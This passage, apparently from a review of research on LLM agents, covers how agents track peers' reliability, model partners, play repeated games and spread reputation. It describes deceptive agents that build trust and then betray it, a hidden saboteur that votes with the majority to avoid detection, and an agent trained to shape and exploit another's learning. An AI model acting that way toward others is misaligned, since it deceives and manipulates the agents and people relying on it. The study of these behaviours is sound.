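Several models identified the reliable peer more often than they followed it. That peer was always right and the others always wrong, so a program that copied whichever peer GPT-5-mini named would have scored 98.9% on MMLU-Pro, while GPT-5-mini itself scored 87.8%. For the trained 4B model, the figures are 96.7% and 82.2%. Only Gemini 3 Flash showed no gap, with 97.8% on both measures.

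Some of this caution is reasonable. When a peer has got five out of five right, the beta formula gives an estimated accuracy of only 6/7, or 0.86, so an agent that is very sure of its own answer should keep it. But GPT-5-mini alone answers only 80% of these questions correctly, so copying the peer would have been better on average even at that cautious estimate.

### A memory of who is good at what

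A single reliability score hides differences between tasks, since a partner may be good at mathematics but poor at finding facts. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) introduces a memory that records partners' reliability separately for each kind of task. A central model uses this memory to choose among several partners' answers.

The system represents each task as a list of numbers, a vector of length 1, so that similar tasks have similar vectors. After a task, it learns whether each partner was right and updates that partner's record, a matrix M:

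new M = γM + ηcφφᵀ

Here φ is the task's vector, c is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and η sets the size of the update. The partner's score on a new task with vector ψ is ψᵀMψ. This score is the partner's right answers minus its wrong ones, with each past task weighted in proportion to the square of its similarity to the new one and older tasks counting less.

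Suppose a partner got three mathematics tasks right and two fact-finding tasks wrong. Similarity is 0.9 between tasks of the same kind and 0.1 between tasks of different kinds, and no discount applies. With η = 1, the partner's score is 3 × 0.81 − 2 × 0.01 = 2.41 on a new mathematics task and 3 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.81 = −1.59 on a new fact-finding task. The beta system would give the partner 4/7, or about 0.57, on both tasks.

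A separate matrix records which partners tend to be right or wrong on the same tasks. Feng and colleagues added it because agreement between two partners is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. It had a small effect on accuracy, from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 3.1.

The central model can use the memory in several ways. In the main one, the system adjusts the model's internal activity according to a partner's record while the model judges that partner's answer. The researchers tested this with three small partners that specialised in mathematics, fact-finding and code. At higher levels of the test, more of the evidence pointed to a partner other than the one that had been reliable before.

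| Central model | Level 0 | Level 50 | Level 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 61.0% → 63.9% | 52.9% → 56.4% | 46.2% → 71.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.9% → 67.7% | 67.7% → 63.8% | 66.1% → 69.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.5% → 71.8% | 68.9% → 66.0% | 71.0% → 77.0% |

(Each cell gives accuracy without and with the memory.)

The smallest model gained the most from the memory at level 90, because without it the model kept choosing the same partner regardless of results. At level 50, where the evidence was evenly divided, the memory made four of the five central models worse. Feng and colleagues say that the memory accurately stored an ambiguous history. That may be true, but ambiguous histories are common, and a better system would give the record less weight when its evidence conflicts.

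The memory also works without the central model's judgement. A simple program can add up the partners' votes, weighted by their scores. On six sets of questions outside the training subjects, this scored about 61% overall, compared with 59.1% for an unweighted majority vote and 57.5% for always using the best single partner. It did slightly better than letting any of the three Qwen3 models judge the answers with the memory's help, but slightly worse than letting Qwen3.5 9B do so, which scored 61.3%.

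Together with the results of Sarker, Zhou and their colleagues, this suggests that recognising a reliable partner and acting on that knowledge are separate skills. Grok needed instructions to use its scores, and GPT-5-mini often ignored the peer it had just named as the most reliable. Similarly, telling models the exact probabilities barely improved their choices in Chu and Huang's experiment. When the right way to use a score is simple, such as weighting a vote, developers can code it. The negotiations are harder to automate because the best vote also depends on what the other parties are likely to accept.

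Σ-Mem needs feedback on which answers were right. Its accuracy rose steadily as Feng and colleagues increased the share of tasks with feedback from 5% to 100%. Feedback is easy to get for code with tests, but for advice or long-term plans it may come too late to be useful.

### Partners that exploit a good record

An agent that uses a record to decide whom to trust can be exploited by a partner that builds a good record in order to abuse that trust, as in the trading game from Lin and Chen's proof. Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing this with language models, by having a peer answer every past question correctly and then answer the current one incorrectly.

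| Model and test | Accuracy alone | Trusted peer is right | Trusted peer turns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, MMLU-Pro | 80.0% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, MMLU-Pro | 80.0% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MMLU-Pro | 85.6% | 97.8% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA | 90.0% | 97.5% | 35.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash, which made the best use of its trust, also lost the most when the trusted peer misled it. On MMLU-Pro, it gained 12.2 points from an honest peer and lost 18.9 to a treacherous one, so consulting peers would help overall only if the trusted peer misled it on fewer than about 39% of questions. On GPQA, the limit is 12%, but this figure is very rough because it rests on 40 questions. For GPT-5-mini on MMLU-Pro, the limit is 88% because that model relied less on its peer.

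Sarker and colleagues told their saboteur that the other agents would judge its behaviour and that it could vote with the majority whenever its vote made no difference. The other agents still spotted it, but it had to block every negotiation to achieve its aim. The experiment did not include a more patient saboteur, which could cooperate in many minor negotiations and then block an important one.

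Discounting old evidence helps an agent react sooner to such a change. The table shows the beta score of a partner that starts to fail after 20 good dealings.

| Failures after 20 good dealings | Score without discount | Score with a discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The undiscounted score would take 21 failures to fall below 0.5, compared with six for the discounted one. But no discount can prevent the first betrayal, and a partner may need to betray only once. The beta system also counts a $10 dealing and a $1,000 dealing equally, so a partner that repeatedly behaves well in nine small dealings and then cheats in a large one would have a discounted score of about 0.87 just before each betrayal.

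A score of 0.87 implies a 13% chance of failure. If a failure loses the full value of the deal, the expected loss is about $1.30 on a $10 deal and $130 on a $1,000 deal. If a check cost $20, only the $1,000 deals would be worth checking. An agent that checked every $1,000 deal would catch this partner the first time it cheated, even though nothing in the score had suggested it would cheat.

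## How agents model each other and adapt over time

An agent profile is one agent's stored description of another agent's goals, skills, habits and probable next actions. A reliability score records only how often a partner behaved well, while a profile can also record when and why. For example, a profile containing the line "cheats when the deal is worth more than $500" would help its owner foresee the betrayals on $1,000 deals that the score misses.

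### Proposing, scoring and revising hypotheses

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an early agent that writes such profiles for itself. The agent records what it has seen a partner do and asks a language model for a hypothesis about the partner's strategy, aims or competence. It then predicts the partner's next move separately under each of its best hypotheses. A correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1, and the hypothesis's value moves 30% of the way towards that result:

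new value = old value + 0.3 × (result − old value)

If a hypothesis has a starting value of 0 and predicts four moves correctly, its value rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. Once the value reaches 0.7, the agent treats the hypothesis as confirmed and plans around it. When the agent prompts the model for a new hypothesis, it includes the best earlier ones so the model can refine them.

One wrong prediction cuts a hypothesis's value from 0.76 to 0.23, or from the maximum of 1 to 0.4. A beta score falls much more slowly. Reacting faster helps with partners that suddenly change strategy. It works less well with partners that act partly at random, because a hypothesis that is right 80% of the time has an average value of only 0.6.

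Scoring hypotheses by their predictions also cannot distinguish two hypotheses until their predictions differ. Suppose after the first $1,000 betrayal the agent considers both "usually honest, with one lapse" and "cheats on large deals". Nine honest $10 deals raise the values of both hypotheses to 0.96. The two predict different outcomes only for the next $1,000 deal, so the agent still needs to check large deals.

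Cross and colleagues tested their agent in 30 scenarios across four games, running each scenario for five episodes. In a two-player version of rock-paper-scissors, it beat every rival method in all nine scenarios. Its rewards were around zero or below while it gathered information, then rose sharply once it had a good hypothesis. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma, it came first in only five of ten scenarios, and a reinforcement learning program without a language model earned more overall. Cross and colleagues suggest that the agent understood its partners well but wasted time walking around the game's map.

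GPT-4 did significantly better than GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B when each ran the same agent, so a stronger model seems to make better use of this method. But the partners were all preset programs, so the experiment didn't test how a strong model would fare against a weak one.

When agents choose what to put in a profile, they concentrate on a few traits. In the negotiations with a hidden saboteur, Sarker and colleagues asked agents that used the free-form method to name their criteria and weights. The agents gave consistency with stated priorities and willingness to compromise 73% to 77% of the weight together, and obstruction at most 3.3%. This may help explain why some agents were slow to lower their ratings of a saboteur that consistently rejected everything. The agents also moved about 30% of the weight between categories from one negotiation to the next, so the same score could mean different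 things in different negotiations.

Sarker and colleagues also ran negotiations in which the saboteur used a different model from the honest parties. Honest agents identified a Gemini 2.5 Flash saboteur in 97% to 99% of assessments and a Grok 4.1 Fast saboteur in 89% to 96%. The accuracy of a profile depends on the agent it describes as well as the agent that writes it. Neither model is clearly stronger, so this is weak evidence about asymmetry in capability.

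### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

An agent can predict its partner correctly and still ignore the prediction. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested this with the game Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but have different favourites. If they match, the player who prefers that option earns 10 points and the other earns 7. If they don't match, neither earns anything.

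Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds of a coordination game with a program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the players matched in half the rounds and it earned 50 points, when following the alternation would have earned it 85. Yet when asked to predict the program's next move, GPT-4 was right from the fifth round onwards, and from the third when it only watched the game. Making it predict before each choice raised the matching rate to 80%. The Grok agents in the negotiations similarly failed to act on their trust scores.

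Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, criticise Hypothetical Minds on similar grounds. They use an iterated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs in each round. Each cell gives the row player's points, then the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Defect | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

The Hypothetical Minds agent played against a tit-for-tat opponent, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. The agent defected to get 10 points, the opponent copied it, and both got stuck on 2 points a round when they could have had 6. Its successor, Reflective Hypothetical Mind, scores hypotheses in the same way but also reviews each round and revises its own strategy. With these additions, the agent broke the cycle and went back to cooperating.

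The review, as the paper defines it, is unlikely to have caused this recovery. It calculates how much more the agent could have earned by changing its own move while the opponent's stayed the same. After mutual defection, that figure is 0, because cooperating would have earned less. After mutual cooperation, it is 4, because defecting would have earned 10 instead of 6. An agent that followed the review literally would therefore move towards defection. The recovery probably came from the language model's own reasoning about later rounds.

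Profiles also added little in this game. Plain GPT-4o, with no profile or review, scored higher than the new system against three of the six opponents. The system's advantage was clearer in rock-paper-scissors and in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o for every language model agent, and most opponents were fixed programs, so the study didn't test how stronger and weaker language models adapt to each other.

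Some newer methods have the agent prepare a response to its partner before it acts. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) adapts an old idea from game theory, in which each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done. If an opponent has played rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, the best response is paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a fifth. In the language model version, the agent reads a summary of the opponent's past policies and writes its own new policy in words. Averaging keeps the response stable, but the agent adapts slowly when an opponent changes its behaviour.

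An agent can also simulate its partner. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues use this approach in repeated negotiations as an alternative to training the model in advance. In *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) used small models in the cooking game Overcooked. Their agent simulated possible futures before each move. It did better than the comparison methods with partners it had never met, and it improved with more computing time. A weak model may therefore be able to make up for some of its weakness by thinking longer about its partner. In Overcooked, though, the partner shares the agent's goal, so it has no reason to mislead the agent.

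### Retaliation and forgiveness among unequal models

Akata and colleagues paired five models of different strength with one another and with copies of themselves in 1,224 games of ten rounds each. GPT-4, the largest, earned 85% of the points it could have had under ideal conditions, and Llama 2 70B earned 70%.

The ranking was different in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Players earned 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned 0. The table gives the points that each model in the left column earned over ten rounds. The fifth model, text-davinci-002, behaved like Llama 2.

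| Model | Against Llama 2 | Against Claude 2 | Against text-davinci-003 | Against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| Claude 2 | 98 | 53 | 88 | 68 |
| text-davinci-003 | 98 | 18 | 77 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 43 | 83 | 80 |

Llama 2, the weakest model, always cooperated. It lost heavily to the two middling models, Claude 2 and text-davinci-003, which defected against it in nine rounds out of ten, but lost nothing to the strongest, GPT-4, which cooperated throughout. Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as generally the best player, but in this table Claude 2 averages 77 points and GPT-4 72, because Claude 2 defected against partners that would have kept cooperating.

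GPT-4 was also unforgiving. When it played a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, it cooperated once and then defected nine times. GPT-4 earned 90 points and the program earned 10. If GPT-4 had forgiven the program straight away, it would have earned 72 points and the program 82.

Refusing to forgive therefore earned GPT-4 more points, though it cut the combined total from 154 to 100. When the prompt explained that the program would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, so the refusal did not come from misunderstanding its partner. It started to cooperate again only when the prompt pointed out that the other player could make mistakes. Both players knew that the game would last ten rounds, and under game theory the best strategy in that case is to defect throughout. The same habit would hurt an agent in a long or open-ended series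 of dealings with a partner that retaliates. All five models are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to how current agents behave.

### Learning in the context window and in the weights

The agents described so far learned only through text. Their experience went into the context window, the text that a model reads before it answers, while the model's weights stayed the same. If a developer deletes the history or the profile, the agent loses what it learned about its partner from that text.

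Training changes a model's weights, so its effects outlast the conversation and can alter how the model treats every later partner. Other systems, such as the reliability memory that Feng and colleagues designed, store information outside the model and leave its weights unchanged.

What a manipulative partner can achieve depends on whether an agent learns in context or through changes to its weights. If the agent learns in context, the partner can get it to write something flattering in its profile of the partner, and the damage lasts until someone corrects or deletes that line. The partner can change the agent's weights only if the agent's developer trains the model on their interactions. In experiments on trust between language models, including the escape-room game and the negotiations, most learning takes place in the context window or in stored scores.

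### How one agent's rule changes what the other learns

Suppose an agent that follows a fixed rule plays the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 6, 10, 0 and 2, against a partner that learns by trial and error. The learner cooperates throughout one ten-round game, defects throughout another, and then keeps whichever strategy earned more.

| Fixed rule | Learner's total if it cooperates | Learner's total if it defects | Habit the learner keeps | Fixed agent's total after that |
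|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 60 | 100 | Defect | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 20 | Defect | 20 |
| Tit-for-tat | 60 | 28 | Cooperate | 60 |

The learner is the same in every row, but it learns to cooperate only when its partner plays tit-for-tat. Opponent shaping means choosing actions to steer a partner's learning in this way.

A shaper can also use the method to take more than its share. Suppose it defects whenever the learner defected in the previous round, and otherwise cooperates only 60% of the time. A learner that always cooperates then earns 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points a round on average. Always defecting earns about 2, and alternating between the two earns 3.4, so the learner should cooperate every time. The shaper then earns 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6, more than the 6 it would get from mutual cooperation. If the shaper cooperated less than half the time, the learner would do better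 by alternating.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model agent can learn to shape another's learning. Both agents ran on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and both learned by updating their weights. The ordinary learner saw only the last round and updated its weights after every 20-round game. The shaper also saw a count of all earlier outcomes and updated its weights only after five games in a row. It could therefore learn how its moves in one game affected the ordinary learner's play in the next. The agents exchanged no messages and chose each move with a single token.

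The table gives average points per round after training. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, each player does best by driving straight while the other swerves. In the stag hunt, both do best by hunting the stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
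| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper rewarded most for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

Shaping hurt the partner in the first three games and helped it in the last two. In the stag hunt, 90% of the pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hares, while every pair with a shaper settled on hunting the stag. Whether shaping is harmful therefore depends on the shaper's goal. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not produce these effects, so the shaper's advantage did not come only from having more information.

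The prisoner's dilemma result is more extreme than any fixed rule could achieve against a competent learner. The partner ended with 0.10 points a round, although it could have earned at least 1.00 by always defecting. During training, the shaper first reduced its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the partner cooperating, and finally lowered it slowly. The partner apparently kept cooperating because it had learned to do so earlier, even after cooperation no longer benefited it.

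The matching pennies results point to the same weakness. A player that chooses at random breaks even on average against any opponent, yet the partner lost almost every round. The theorems on exploiting learners show that no opponent can keep winning like this in the long run against a learner whose regret shrinks towards zero. These results therefore depend on the partner's poor learning method as well as the shaper's skill, and a better learner might lose much less.

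Both agents used the same small model, so the experiment by Garcia Segura and colleagues does not show whether larger models are better at shaping other agents or smaller ones are easier to shape. The result also does not apply directly to agents that learn in context, which can change their behaviour after reading one sentence about their partner.

### Reputation among many agents

In a large population, an agent may never meet the same partner twice, so it cannot reward or punish anyone directly, but it can still use what others report. Researchers study this with the donor game, in which one agent can give up an amount c so that another gains a larger amount b. Suppose donors know a recipient's reputation with probability q, and give unless they know the recipient is selfish. An agent that gives and receives once per round earns b − c, while one that never gives earns (1 − q)b. Giving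 therefore earns more when q is greater than c/b. If the donor gives up 1 and the recipient gains 3, donors need to know reputations more than a third of the time.

Reputation can also destroy cooperation if the record doesn't include why an agent refused to give. Suppose 10% of agents never give and everyone knows it. The other 90% give only to agents in good standing, and anyone who refuses to give loses its standing until it next gives. An honest agent that refuses a selfish one then looks selfish, and the honest agents that refuse to help it lose their standing too. The share of honest agents in good standing is multiplied by 0.9 in each round, so it falls to 35% after ten rounds and 12% after twenty. The collapse stops if agents don't lose standing for refusing an agent in bad standing.

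Agents need a profile that records whom a partner refused and why, not just a count of refusals. Language models can read and write such reasons, which older reputation systems could not easily do. Sarker and colleagues cite RepuNet, a system in which language model agents track their peers' reputations in social dilemmas.

### Conventions and committed minorities

Populations also settle on conventions, such as a shared name for an object, that are useful mainly because everyone follows them. A group that refuses to follow the convention can sometimes overturn it. Suppose a large population uses an old name, and a committed share c always uses a new one. In each round, every other agent uses whichever name most of its last three partners used. If x is the share of all agents now using the new name, an ordinary agent hears it from at least two of three partners with probability 3x² − 2x³.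 The share in the next round is therefore

new x = c + (1 − c)(3x² − 2x³)

The tipping point is a committed minority of exactly one ninth, or about 11.1%. With a minority of 10%, use of the new name rises to about 17% and stops there, while with 12% it keeps growing until everyone has switched.

| Meetings each agent remembers | Committed minority needed to overturn the convention |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any size |
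| 3 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 16.5% |
| Very many | Almost 50% |

Agents with short memories are thus much easier to sway. Real language models may also prefer one name from the start, which would lower the threshold for that name and raise it for the other. The calculation gives every ordinary agent the same ability, so it doesn't cover strong agents leading weak ones. The minority also needs no skill, since a script that repeated one word would have the same effect. Unlike the persuaders in the simulated social networks, the minority makes no arguments.
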